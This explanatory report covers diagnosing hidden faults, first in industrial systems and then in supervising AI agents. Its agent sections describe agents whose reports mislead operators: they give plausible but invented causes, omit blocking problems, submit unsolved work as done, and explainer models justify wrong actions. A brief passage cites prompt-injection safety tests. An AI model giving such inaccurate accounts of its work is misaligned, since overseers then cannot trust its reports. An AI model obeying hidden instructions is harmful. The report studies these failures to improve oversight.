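Such an agent can repair a fault it has misdiagnosed, so a supervisor who sees the system working again may wrongly conclude that the diagnosis was right. In SREGym, agents repaired the fault in 68% to 89% of runs after a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% of runs after a wrong one.

Clark and colleagues give two reasons for the second figure. Sometimes the agent recognised a familiar symptom and applied a standard remedy, such as a restart, without understanding the cause. At other times, it noticed that the failure persisted, formed a new hypothesis and tried again, so it may have understood the fault by the end even though its original diagnosis was wrong. Some of the "wrong" diagnoses were partly right, since an agent could satisfy six of the nine questions and still fail.

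The table shows how much the outcome of the repair should change a checker's confidence in the original diagnosis, calculated from the results without noise.

| Agent and model | Diagnosis correct before the repair is known | Correct if the repair works | Correct if the repair fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 80% | 48% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% | 46% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 70% | 31% |
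| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40% | 68% | 22% |

A working repair from Claude Code should raise a checker's confidence in its diagnosis only from 73% to 80%. A working repair is stronger evidence for Stratus with Kimi K2.5, the weakest agent, because it seldom repaired a fault that it had misdiagnosed. As an agent gets better at repairing faults it has misdiagnosed, its successful repairs become weaker evidence that its diagnoses are correct.

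In some conditions, a successful repair was not evidence of a correct diagnosis. On the 13 new problems without noise, Claude Code's diagnosis was correct in 11 of the 29 runs where the repair worked and in 4 of the 10 where it failed, or about 40% either way. With noise, it was correct in 19 of 30 and 1 of 9, so the lack of a difference without noise may partly be chance. Gogleva and colleagues found a clearer case, in which Anthropic's Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty to health but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. Because every repair worked, seeing one succeed would not have helped a checker tell whether the diagnosis was right.

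The models could succeed without the right diagnosis because a change further along the network can compensate for a fault, much as the tank's controller compensates for a leak. This may be enough for a while if the operator only needs the system running again, but not if the original fault can grow or the same fault exists elsewhere.

The agent's written explanation can also seem more convincing than it should. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a test based on reports of cloud outages, found that models often described the symptom correctly and then added a plausible but invented cause. In one case, a model correctly named file upload as the affected function but blamed a generic fault in the service behind it. The real cause was a changed setting in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. Automatic scoring still rated the answer highly because it shared so many words with the correct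 one. A human reader could make a similar mistake, since the easiest part of the explanation to confirm is the part the reader already knows.

Fully checking a diagnosis takes much more work than it did in the life-support simulation. The agents in SREGym typically ran about 19 to 28 commands to inspect the system before changing anything, whereas the students could verify most diagnoses with two to four readings. Even with so few readings needed, the students checked slightly less thoroughly when a fault was more complex.

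A supervisor may also have less evidence that a repair worked than SREGym's researchers did, because their program tested whether the fault itself was gone. In ITBench, an older set of tests, an agent could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting parts of the system, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place.

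## Which remedies help operators find hidden faults

After a restart clears an alert, an operator can tell whether the defect is still there only by checking a measurement that the defect would change. Many systems have no such measurement, so the most direct remedy is to add one.

### Better measurements

The light for the relief valve at Three Mile Island showed only that the valve had been signaled to close. A sensor on the valve itself would have shown that it was open. The Halden experiments are good evidence that such a sensor would help, because every crew whose display showed the valve as open dealt with it in time.

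A position sensor does not measure flow, and a valve that appears shut can still leak, as it did in the American simulator study. A separate sensor in the discharge pipe can reveal such a leak if its readings have few other plausible causes. Three Mile Island had a temperature sensor there, but the operators discounted its readings, partly because a small leak always kept the pipe warm. Repairing that leak would have made the sensor more useful without any new equipment.

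Operators also have to look at the extra instrument. Researchers have found that people have trouble switching to a backup instrument when their usual one fails.

### Residuals

Most alarms compare one reading with a fixed limit. Such checks usually do not allow a diagnosis, according to Isermann, in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, so engineers developed methods that use a model of the process to compare several readings with each other. For the leaking tank, the model is the balance of water, and the residual is:

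residual = inflow − outflow − A · dh/dt

The last term is the rate at which the tank stores water, calculated from the level sensor. In a healthy tank the residual is zero. With the leak, the inflow is 11 L/s, the outflow is 10 L/s and the level is steady, so the residual is 1 L/s, which equals the leak rate.

The operator then raises the outflow to 12 L/s, and the level starts to fall. The inflow is now 12 L/s and the tank is losing 1 L/s of its stored water, so the residual is 12 − 12 + 1, which is still 1 L/s. An operator who sees that the residual stayed the same while the level and inflow changed can tell that the fault came before the action.

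*Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) recommends estimating the size of a fault so that operators can tell a partial failure from a complete one and respond accordingly.

In practice the residual is never zero, because no meter is perfect. If each flow meter is accurate to within 1%, their errors alone could produce a residual of about 0.2 L/s. An alarm set at 0.3 L/s would catch the 1 L/s leak but miss a leak of 0.1 L/s. A lower setting would catch smaller leaks but raise more false alarms. *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis Capabilities for Wind Turbine Hydraulic Pitch Systems* (2023), which covers the machinery that sets the angle of a turbine's blades, notes that the structure of the equations shows which faults a residual could reveal, but not how strongly it will respond to them.

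Some faults leave this residual at zero however accurate the meters are. Suppose the level sensor always reads 0.1 m too high while the inflow and outflow are both 10 L/s. The level reading is steady and the flows match, so the residual is zero. It is nonzero only while the error is growing. If the 0.1 m error develops over an hour, the residual averages about 0.06 L/s, which the errors in the flow meters would hide. To find a constant error, the designer has to add a second level sensor and compare the two readings.

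### Detecting a fault and locating it

A residual that moves away from zero indicates a fault, but several faults may move it the same way. To locate (or "isolate") the fault, the operator needs a set of residuals that respond differently to different faults. The table uses three for the tank: the water balance, the valve's commanded flow minus the metered inflow, and the main level sensor minus a second one. The outflow is 10 L/s except in the last row, where the operator has raised it to 12 L/s.

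| Fault | Water balance | Command minus inflow | Main level minus second level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of 1 L/s | 1 L/s | 0 | 0 |
| Inflow meter reads 1 L/s high | 1 L/s | −1 L/s | 0 |
| Outflow meter reads 1 L/s low | 1 L/s | 0 | 0 |
| Main level sensor reads 0.1 m high | 0 | 0 | 0.1 m |
| Second level sensor reads 0.1 m low | 0 | 0 | 0.1 m |
| Inlet valve stuck at 10 L/s | 0 | 2 L/s | 0 |

Together the three residuals detect all six faults, but they locate only two of them. A leak produces the same residuals as a faulty outflow meter, and an error in one level sensor produces the same residuals as the opposite error in the other. Comparing the outflow meter with the pump's setting would distinguish a leak from a faulty meter, and measuring the level with a dipstick would show which level sensor is wrong.

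Engineers can work out which faults a diagnostic system could tell apart before they build anything. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) does this for a system of three tanks with six possible faults. For each fault, a matrix marks the other faults that would remain possible diagnoses. Ideally, each fault has one residual that responds only to that fault.

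Detecting hidden faults sometimes takes only a few sensors. In *Model-based fault-detection and diagnosis*, Isermann gives the example of the electric motor that controls an aircraft's cabin pressure, where four measurements are enough to detect several different faults.

Residuals work less well when every part is sound and the fault lies in how the parts fit together, as with the infusion device. Kuhn and de Kleer, in *Diagnosis with Incomplete Models*, call these interaction faults. Engineers could model every possible interaction only if they already knew them all. A cruder check on the whole system may do better. A scale under the drug bag would have shown the bag emptying while the drop count was zero, whatever the cause.

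### Displays that show physical relations

Someone has to define a residual, the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicts, before it can reveal a fault. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in 1992, instead tries to show operators the physical relations between the system's variables, so that they can notice a mismatch nobody anticipated.

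A conventional display, called a mimic diagram, shows the pipes and tanks with each reading beside its part. An ecological display of the tank might instead show the inflow and outflow as two bars, one above the other, with a line joining their ends. If the flows match, the line is vertical and the level should be steady. With the 1 L/s leak, the line slants because inflow exceeds outflow, yet the level beside it does not rise.

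Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested ecological displays on a full simulator of a 1,200-megawatt boiling-water reactor, with six crews from the plant it copies. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern the turbine operators.

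The crews used three sets of displays. One copied the plant's original wall panels on a computer screen, another added some graphics and small trend charts to the same diagrams, and the third was ecological. After about six hours of training, each crew ran six scenarios, three that the plant's procedures covered and three that they did not. An expert scored the operators against a list of ideal actions in the five to ten minutes before any alarm and again in the 30 to 40 minutes that followed.

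The ecological displays gave a marked advantage only before the first alarm in scenarios that the procedures did not cover, which is the situation that matters most for hidden faults. Elsewhere the differences between displays were negligible, even after the alarm in the same scenarios, where the theory also predicted an advantage. Lau and colleagues suggest that the displays made little difference after the alarm because operators were mostly carrying out plans rather than solving problems, and because all three displays had the same controls.

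The result is encouraging but not strong. Each crew used each display only once per scenario type, so the advantage is based on six runs per display. The researchers also adjusted the scores for how difficult the operators had found the work. The expert could presumably see which display a crew was using, which might have affected the scoring.

*Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Kwok, 2007) appears to report on the same experiment. Operators using the ecological displays did about as well as those using traditional ones on three measures of how well they understood the state of the plant. The operators were new to the ecological displays, so Kwok expects more training to help. Another paper from the research programme argues that the displays do improve this understanding.

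### Ecological displays with poor sensors

A display that combines readings can mislead operators when one of the readings is wrong. Suppose the tank's ecological display used the valve's commanded flow instead of a metered inflow. If the valve stuck at 10 L/s while the outflow and the commanded inflow both rose to 12 L/s, the display would show what looked like a 2 L/s leak. The operator could see that something was wrong but would look for a leak instead of a stuck valve.

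Reising (1999), in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, found a similar pattern in a simulated pasteurisation plant. The ecological display seemed to help people diagnose faults when dedicated sensors supplied its values. When it had to derive them from sensors elsewhere in the plant, people still detected faults and reasoned about them better than with a mimic diagram, but their diagnoses were less accurate. On average, neither display was better for diagnosis or control.

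In a related experiment, people diagnosed faults best with an ecological display and full instrumentation. With minimal instrumentation, people using the ecological display did slightly worse than those using a conventional one, although that difference could be due to chance. Installing an ecological display without enough sensors may therefore not improve diagnosis.

Ecological displays seem to work better with noisy sensors. In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) gradually increased the sensor noise in a simulated water-heating system. At every noise level, people with the ecological display reached their targets faster and overshot them less. But they were controlling the system, not diagnosing a fault. Random noise also tends to average out over time, unlike a constant error or a stuck gauge.

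### A fresh observer

Operators may still hold on to a wrong explanation even when the display contradicts it. Woods and colleagues report that it usually takes someone with a fresh view of the situation to break a fixation. This fits the garden-path example, because a newcomer who hears all the contrary cues together is less likely to dismiss each one as a fluke.

The heart attack trial suggests that a newcomer may lose this advantage if the crew starts with its diagnosis. The crew should therefore give the newcomer the readings and the recent actions before sharing its diagnosis.

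Studies of who catches errors also suggest that people need help catching this type of mistake. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, analysed pilots' incident reports and distinguished slips, where the intention is right but carried out badly, from mistakes, where the intention itself is wrong. Pilots seemed to catch most slips themselves. Mistakes and forgotten actions usually came to light because an air traffic controller intervened. However, pilots seldom report errors they correct at once, so the reports make outside help look more necessary than it is.

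Alexander also describes an experiment by Allwood, in which 16 people solved statistical problems while thinking aloud. Unaided, they caught 87% of their errors in carrying out a method but only 52% of their errors in choosing one, which left nearly half of their wrong choices for someone else to find.

Woods and colleagues suggest three ways an organisation can provide a fresh view: adding a person with a different background, having some team members form their views separately, or appointing a devil's advocate to criticise the team's assessment. They say these techniques could work in principle but give no success rates. A devil's advocate seems the weakest of the three, because someone who has watched the same events in the same order may have been misled in the same way. The criticism also takes up time when the crew is right.

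It is also hard to know when to call for help, since a fixated crew does not think it needs any. Van der Vlugt and Wieringa, in a conference volume edited by Johnson, conclude that the remedies in the studies they examined all aim to prevent fixation, and that none reliably breaks it once it has started. A fixed schedule for outside help would avoid relying on the crew's judgement. For example, a colleague from outside the control room could review the readings every 20 minutes during an emergency.

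### Training in diagnosis

Automation makes training more important. Bainbridge argues that when operators have to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

In *Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making*, Mumaw, Swatzler and colleagues (1994) reviewed 19 techniques for teaching cognitive skills. They also wrote 12 severe accident scenarios to identify what operators would have to do, including working out the state of the plant and updating that assessment based on the results of their own actions. They recommend giving trainees a model of expert performance and having them judge their own work against it. They identify promising methods but do not measure how much any of them would improve a crew's diagnoses.

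Naikar and Saunders, in the volume edited by Johnson, propose leaving errors uncorrected in a simulator so that trainees learn what the consequences look like and how to recover. They describe an instructor in a two-seat strike aircraft who deliberately selects the wrong weapons mode to see whether the pilot notices. Normally the instructor points out the error if the pilot misses it, but in the simulator the pilot would have to deal with the consequences. Naikar and Saunders call their first trials encouraging but give no figures.

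The life-support experiments provide better evidence for a narrower kind of training. Students who had seen the aid give one wrong diagnosis were less likely to follow another, but seeing an aid miss faults did not have this effect. Training should therefore include the kind of failure that operators need to catch. For a hidden fault, this means practising with a display that looks normal, and including some runs in which the operator's own action is the whole cause of the problem.

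### Procedures that do not need a diagnosis

A crew can often protect a plant without knowing what is wrong with it. Mumaw and colleagues explain that before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear plants based their emergency planning and training on single failures, such as a burst steam generator tube. A procedure for one event helps only a crew that has identified the event, and at Three Mile Island several things had gone wrong together.

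Symptom-based procedures start from readings that matter whatever the cause, such as pressure, the amount of cooling water and how close that water is to boiling. When a reading crosses a limit, the crew takes the listed action. A rule to keep or restore injection whenever the cooling water was close to boiling would probably have saved the core at Three Mile Island, whatever the operators believed about the relief valve. In the American simulator study, crew 11 started safety injection because of a written criterion of this kind, although the crew had earlier blamed the cooldown.

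These procedures have gaps, and the simulator crews ran into several. A criterion can mislead the crew if the instrument is faulty. At Halden, two stuck gauges stayed just above the level at which emergency cooling was required. A step may also fail to account for the crew's own actions. In one step, the crew had to check whether the steam pressure was "stable or increasing" while they were cooling the plant. The loss-of-cooling procedure also did not mention a leaking relief valve.

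A crew that follows a criterion may also act when nothing is broken, as crew 8 did when it started safety injection when there was no leak and put its feedwater at risk. This risk is often worth taking, but the harm can be serious.

Symptom-based procedures therefore give crews more time for diagnosis but do not replace it. Mumaw and colleagues conclude from studies of simulated emergencies that crews assess the situation for themselves even when they have a procedure. The researchers expect this assessment to matter more in a severe accident, when the guidance may be less specific and the readings less reliable.

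### Testing an explanation

An operator with two plausible explanations can sometimes do something that will distinguish them, as crew M did by closing the block valve.

Suppose a crew thinks there is a 30% chance that the relief valve is leaking. If it is, closing the block valve will stop the pressure in the discharge tank from rising within a few minutes 95% of the time. If it is not, the pressure will stop rising anyway 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a leaking valve rises to 80% if the pressure stops rising and falls to 2% if it doesn't.

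If the crew instead starts a pump to add water, the level will recover 90% of the time with a leak and 95% without one. A recovery therefore lowers the probability of a leak only from 30% to 29%. Adding water may be the right treatment, but it is almost useless as a test for a leak, and a crew that treats it as a test may take the recovery as proof that nothing was leaking.

Before acting, the operator should work out what each possible explanation of the fault predicts, and skip any test for which they all predict the same result. Reading another instrument is usually safer than changing something. If a change is necessary, it should be reversible and do no serious harm under any of the remaining explanations. The operator should make only that change, then wait long enough for the process to respond. The same rules apply to replacing a suspect part or AI agent.

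The table applies the rule to the tank after the operator has raised the outflow to 12 L/s and the level has begun to fall.

| Test | Result with a 1 L/s leak | Result with the inlet valve stuck at 10 L/s | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the inflow meter with the valve's command | Both are 12 L/s | Meter reads 10 L/s, command is 12 | None |
| Return the outflow to 10 L/s and wait | Level stops falling, then rises 3 cm a minute | Level stops falling and stays there | Users receive less water |
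| Command the inlet valve shut and stop the pump | Level falls 3 cm a minute | Level rises 30 cm a minute | Tank may overflow |

Reading the meter is the best choice. If there is no meter, the operator can undo the increase in outflow, but only the level's behaviour after it stops falling distinguishes the two faults. An operator who stops watching as soon as the fall ends will probably conclude that the extra outflow was the whole problem. Shutting everything off gives the clearest result, but it is dangerous if one of the two explanations is true.

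Sometimes the only informative test is one that the operator cannot reverse. Crew A had found the leak but left the block valve open for fear that, once closed, it would not open again. Flight director Glynn Lunney faced a similar choice in 1970, after an explosion on Apollo 13. The oxygen pressure was falling, and the controllers wanted to close the valve supplying one of the three fuel cells that generated the spacecraft's electricity. They had already ordered the valve to another cell closed. Closing the second valve would mean losing two-thirds of the main power supply, even if they later found a way to restore the oxygen.

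As Woods and colleagues recount, Lunney first made the checks that could do no harm. He asked whether the pressure was still falling or might be levelling off. The controller replied that the fall had slowed, but only as much as the lower pressure would explain. The controller consulted the supporting specialists again, and they all agreed. Lunney gave the order 79 minutes after the explosion. Nobody in the control room knew that the explosion had already shut both valves.

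## Supervising AI agents when the fault lies elsewhere

Apollo 13's controllers had only one spacecraft, so they could not repeat the explosion with a different valve closed. A person supervising an AI agent can often rerun a task, which makes some hidden faults much easier to find. But an agent is less predictable than a valve, and it also writes the report that its operator reads.

### An AI agent as a control loop

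An AI agent works in a cycle much like the water tank's. The model reads the result of its last tool call, decides what remains to be done and makes another call. Any part of this cycle can have a hidden fault.

| Part of a control loop | Counterpart in an AI agent | Example of a hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The operator's prompt | An edit removes an instruction that mattered |
| Sensor | Tool results, such as search results or file contents | A search tool returns old pages without an error message |
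| Controller | The model | The model misreads a correct result |
| Actuator | Tool calls that change something | An editing tool reports success but changes nothing |
| Status display | The agent's report | The report leaves out a missing file |

*AgentStepper* (2026), which presents a debugging tool for agents, describes a real case of the editing fault in RepairAgent, a program that fixes software bugs. RepairAgent failed to apply its changes to the code, yet the tool call returned a success message. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled operators in the same way.

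In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly found that the two birthplaces of US presidents farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and that mistake went into the final answer.

An agent can also mask a fault by compensating for it, as the tank's controller does. If a search tool returns nothing useful, the agent may answer from what it learned in training. Its answers may be right often enough that nobody checks the tool.

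An operator who gets a bad answer will probably suspect the model or the prompt first, since those are the parts they can see. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviews research and practitioners' records and concludes that many apparent model failures originate elsewhere in the system. The fault may lie in the document search, the stored state or the test used to judge the work.

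### Where the comparison breaks down

An engineer can define exactly what a healthy tank should do because its controller acts on a subtraction, but most agents' tasks have no such definition. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that the same request can have several acceptable answers, depending partly on who is asking. An engineer can therefore seldom calculate a single residual for the whole agent, but can calculate simple ones for its parts.

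The agent's behaviour also varies between runs. A model usually picks its words partly at random, so the agent may make different tool calls and reach different results in two runs with the same prompt and tools. When one run fails, the operator may not be able to tell whether something is broken or the failure happened by chance.

However, the operator usually has a much better record of what happened than an accident investigator does. A harness can store every tool call and result, along with any reasoning the model wrote down. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) cites work by Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, who found that some failures caused by contaminated inputs were visible only in the record of the run, so checking final outcomes alone missed them.

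In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. For example, if a search tool returns an old page, the log will accurately record that page but will not contain the newer one the tool should have found.

AI agents probably differ most from other automated systems in how they report their status. Most control panels show the operator readings that don't depend on the controller's own account of events. An agent's report comes from the same model that did the work, so a false tool result can mislead both the model and the operator. The model also selects what to include. If the report omits a missing file that blocked part of the work, the operator will look for the cause of a poor result among the things the report does mention.

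Submitted work is also weak evidence by itself that an agent has solved its task. Jarmak cites 1,750 runs of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

### Explanations of a corrupted reading

Some developers add a second model to explain what an automated system is doing. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) tested whether such a model would notice a bad sensor. The paper's agent tracked electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation. At each hourly step, a language model received the agent's latest reading, estimate, forecast and action, and wrote one sentence explaining the action.

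The researchers added 600 megawatts to ten successive demand readings. They chose 600 because it was just outside the normal range, at about one and a half times the agent's usual error of 403 megawatts. The agent's estimate of demand drifted by up to 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model each explained all ten steps. They did not question the readings in any of the 30 explanations, and one model described the agent's response to a false reading as routine.

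The 30 explanations all come from a single episode with one size of error, so they are far from 30 independent tests. All three models are also old. Raval and colleagues prompted the models to explain why the agent had chosen its action and to focus on practical implications rather than the mathematics, which did little to encourage them to look for a broken sensor. They also did not try a simple residual on the same data. If a residual would have missed the error too, it is less surprising that the explanations did not mention it.

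In a separate test, the researchers picked 20 steps per model at which the agent had moved generation in the wrong direction. The models justified the wrong action in 51 of the 60 cases. Here too the prompt implied that the action had a good reason, so the figure partly reflects the models following the prompt.

Raval and colleagues say they did not test any human operators. Their experiment therefore provides evidence about the text an operator might read. Whether that text would mislead the operator has to be inferred from older research on automation bias.

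### A taxonomy of agent faults

Developers' own records give a broader picture of what breaks. For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected 13,602 closed bug reports and accepted code changes from 40 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They examined 385 faults by hand, sampled at random in proportion to each project type's share of the full set, and sorted them into 34 types under four headings.

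| Where the fault was | Faults | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | An updated software library no longer works with the agent |
| Reasoning and control | 86 | The agent's program selects an unsupported model or fails to stop the agent |
| Context and memory | 67 | One component sends data in a format that the next cannot read |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | The agent's request lacks valid login details |

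These counts total 370, slightly fewer than the sample. Even in the second row, most of the faults are in the software around the model, such as wrong settings or a miscount of how much text it has processed.

The sample does not show that the model is to blame for less than a quarter of the failures an operator sees, because it came from bug reports on widely used Python projects that were active in mid-2025. Of the 385 faults, 234 were in frameworks, the general-purpose code from which developers build agents, and only 37 were in finished applications. A developer who gets a foolish answer from a model may not report it as a bug in the framework, and a fault that nobody noticed could not enter the sample.

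Shah and colleagues also looked for symptoms and causes that often occurred together. The most common symptoms were data that a component could not read or accept (80 cases) and errors that stopped a run (68). The most common causes were mismatched data formats (101 cases) and "dependency drift" (79), in which outside software changes but the agent's code is not updated to match. The table lists the strongest links between symptoms and causes.

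| Symptom | Associated cause | Cases with that cause |
|---|---|---|
| Required software will not install | Dependency drift | 26 of 28 |
| The agent's program will not build | Dependency drift | 18 of 32 |
| The agent behaves oddly | Complicated handling of the agent's stored state | 12 of 24 |
| Calls to the model fail | Changes in the model provider's interface | 10 of 22 |
| The program crashes on an error it should have handled | Errors not passed on properly between components | 19 of 45 |

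Installation failures nearly always had the same cause, so the symptom almost identifies the fault. Odd behaviour is much less informative, because half of those cases had a cause other than the agent's stored state. An agent that behaves oddly also often keeps running, so the operator has no error message to start from.

The researchers also calculated how often each type of fault produced each symptom, but an operator who sees a symptom needs to know which fault probably caused it. For instance, faults in error handling accounted for only 18 of the 45 unhandled errors, even though two-thirds of those faults appeared as unhandled errors. The other 27 errors had different origins and may have surfaced several steps after the fault.

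Some of the faults would hide others. In 47 cases, the software handled failures badly, for example by suppressing an error message and carrying on. Another five affected the logs or measurements that developers use for diagnosis. The researchers surveyed 145 developers, and about 84% said the classification covered the faults they had encountered. One respondent added that many failures produce output that looks correct but is logically wrong. The survey supports the list of faults but does not measure how common each one is in practice.

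### Finding the responsible step

A failed run may contain dozens of steps by several agents, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the step that caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately makes the system fail. It also defines step accuracy, the share of runs in which a method picks that step, and agent accuracy, the share in which it picks a step by the right agent. Agent accuracy is more lenient because one agent may take many steps.

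The Who&When benchmark of 2025 began much of this work. It contains 184 failed runs, according to *DeFA* (2026), and human annotators marked the agent and step responsible in each. Its creators tried giving a model the whole log, showing it one step at a time, and having it search by repeatedly halving the log. Huo and colleagues report that even the leading models of the time were poor at locating the responsible step.

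Newer models still do poorly at the task when they are simply prompted to go through the log. *ReCast* (2026) reports results from October 2026 for GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash on Who&When and a later benchmark, TraceElephant. When the models read the log step by step, their first choice was right in about 11% to 32% of runs, depending on the model and the set of runs. A random choice from a 40-step log would be right 2.5% of the time, so the models do find useful evidence, but an operator who relied on them would still usually look in the wrong place. The strongest models now available may do better.

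Guo and colleagues tried a more structured method on 1,228 failed runs. Their system first estimates which earlier step each decision relied on. It then checks whether the decision used that information correctly, which would distinguish the agent that misread "Braintree" from any agent that repeated the mistake. This improved step accuracy by 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points over giving the same model the whole log at once. In the four sets of runs where the researchers separated the effects of the two parts, checking how one step used another helped consistently, but knowing which steps were connected helped only sometimes.

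*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that every method it compares is much less accurate at identifying the step where a failure began than the agent responsible. An operator may therefore learn which agent to examine without learning what went wrong. The correct answer can also be a matter of opinion. DeFA notes that some runs in a newer benchmark have several acceptable answers.

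That newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, avoids some of the guesswork about what caused a failure by creating the failures itself. It replayed the first part of successful runs exactly and then introduced an error, which produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. However, introduced errors may differ from those that arise naturally.

These scores also may not show how well a method finds faults outside the agents, because the definition above requires the answer to be a step that some agent took. If a search tool returned an outdated page and the agent quoted it accurately, the earliest wrong statement in the log might be the agent's. A method could score well by picking that step, even though the operator needed to know about the search tool.

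### Reading a log and running a test

*DoVer* (2025) describes an attribution based only on logs as an untested hypothesis. It tests the hypothesis by editing the suspected step, running the system again and checking whether it gets further. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) want researchers to provide this kind of evidence whenever they blame a failure on something earlier in a run. They propose stopping the agent at a saved point, changing only the suspected item and letting the agent continue.

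One of their own analyses shows what can go wrong otherwise. They looked at safety tests in which attackers hid instructions in the material an agent reads, and asked which kind of material led to the most unsafe actions. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but 84.6% of the tests they could classify used such responses. There was no sign in the data that service responses were more dangerous than local files, though someone who saw only the first figure could mistake them for the main danger.

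Pakhomov and Nijkamp also summarise experiments in which researchers did make the change. In one, called ChainSWE, coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but 36.5% when each agent started from the code left by earlier work. The researchers attributed 48% of the later failures to the inherited code. An operator who looked only at the last agent's work would have blamed the wrong part of the process in many of those cases.

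In another experiment, the researchers took a wrong statement from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the statement rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. The problems were in mathematics and logic, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that a separate agent may catch an error more readily than the agent that made it, as newcomers do in human teams.

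### A prompt edit and a stale search tool

An operator can use the same method to determine whether their own action caused a problem. Suppose an agent answers employees' questions about a company's travel rules by searching the company's documents. On Monday morning the operator shortens the agent's prompt. At about the same time, the search tool starts returning out-of-date versions of the pages, though it still responds quickly and reports no error. The agent's accuracy on a set of test questions falls from 90% before Monday to 50%.

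The operator blames the prompt edit, but the search tool has also gone stale, so two things differ between the old results and the new ones. Blaming the edit is a reasonable first explanation, because the problem appeared after it and recent changes are often the cause. Nothing in the log looks broken either, since the agent searches, finds a relevant page and quotes it accurately.

To separate them, the operator needs the two missing combinations. The table gives the share of correct answers that three different explanations would produce.

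| Combination | Only the tool matters | Only the edit matters | The edit removed a safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, repaired tool | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| New prompt, repaired tool | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Old prompt, stale tool | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| New prompt, stale tool | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The operator has already seen the results in the first and last rows, which are the same under all three explanations. Only the middle rows can help show which one is right. If the new prompt does well with the repaired tool, the edit did no harm by itself. If the old prompt does badly with the stale tool, the fault can occur without the edit.

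The last column is the most misleading case. Suppose the old prompt told the agent to check the date on every page and look for a newer version. The edit removed that instruction, which had partly protected the agent from old pages. Restoring the old prompt raises the score from 50% to 80%, and the operator may stop there, believing the edit was the whole problem. But the search tool is still broken, and every other agent that uses it still gets old pages.

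The operator may not have a repaired tool to test with, because nobody suspects the tool yet. The operator can instead give the agent the current documents directly. Replaying search results saved before Monday is less reliable, because the new prompt may lead the agent to search for something those results do not cover.

Before running anything, the operator could open one of the pages the agent quoted and compare it with the current version. This takes a minute and might reveal the fault. An engineer could automate the check by computing a residual, the date of the latest version minus the date of the version the tool returned. The swap test would still be useful afterwards, because the edit may have done harm even if the tool is broken.

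### Why one run is not enough

If the operator restores the old prompt and asks one question, a correct answer is only weak evidence that the edit was to blame, though it will seem to confirm it. Even if only the tool matters, the agent will answer correctly half the time. If the first two explanations in the table start out equally likely, one correct answer raises the probability that the edit was to blame from 50% to only 64%, while one wrong answer lowers it to 17%.

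Running each of the four combinations once is not much better. If only the tool matters, the operator would see the expected pattern, with two successes from the repaired tool and two failures from the stale one, only about 20% of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20

More runs quickly reduce the confusion. The next table compares the repaired tool (90% correct answers) with the stale one (50%) on the same prompt.

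| Runs with each tool | Chance that the stale tool does at least as well |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 20 | 0.2% |

Detecting smaller effects takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80% by the usual statistical standard, the operator would need about 200 runs of each combination. Jarmak recommends comparing the results question by question, which reduces uncertainty because some questions are harder than others whatever the prompt. The operator should therefore use the same set of questions for each combination.

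Companies already use tests of this kind. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for maintaining customer-service agents that reruns failed cases where feasible, changing the model, the written instructions and the tools separately. The system does not assume that a change caused a failure just because the two coincided, and if the test cannot isolate one cause, it records several causes or "unknown". One reason for this caution is that the company uses the failures to improve the model. If it blamed the model for a broken tool, it might train the model to work around the tool, and the fault would become harder to see. However, testing every combination of the three components, each either changed or unchanged, takes eight sets of runs, or 160 runs at 20 per set.

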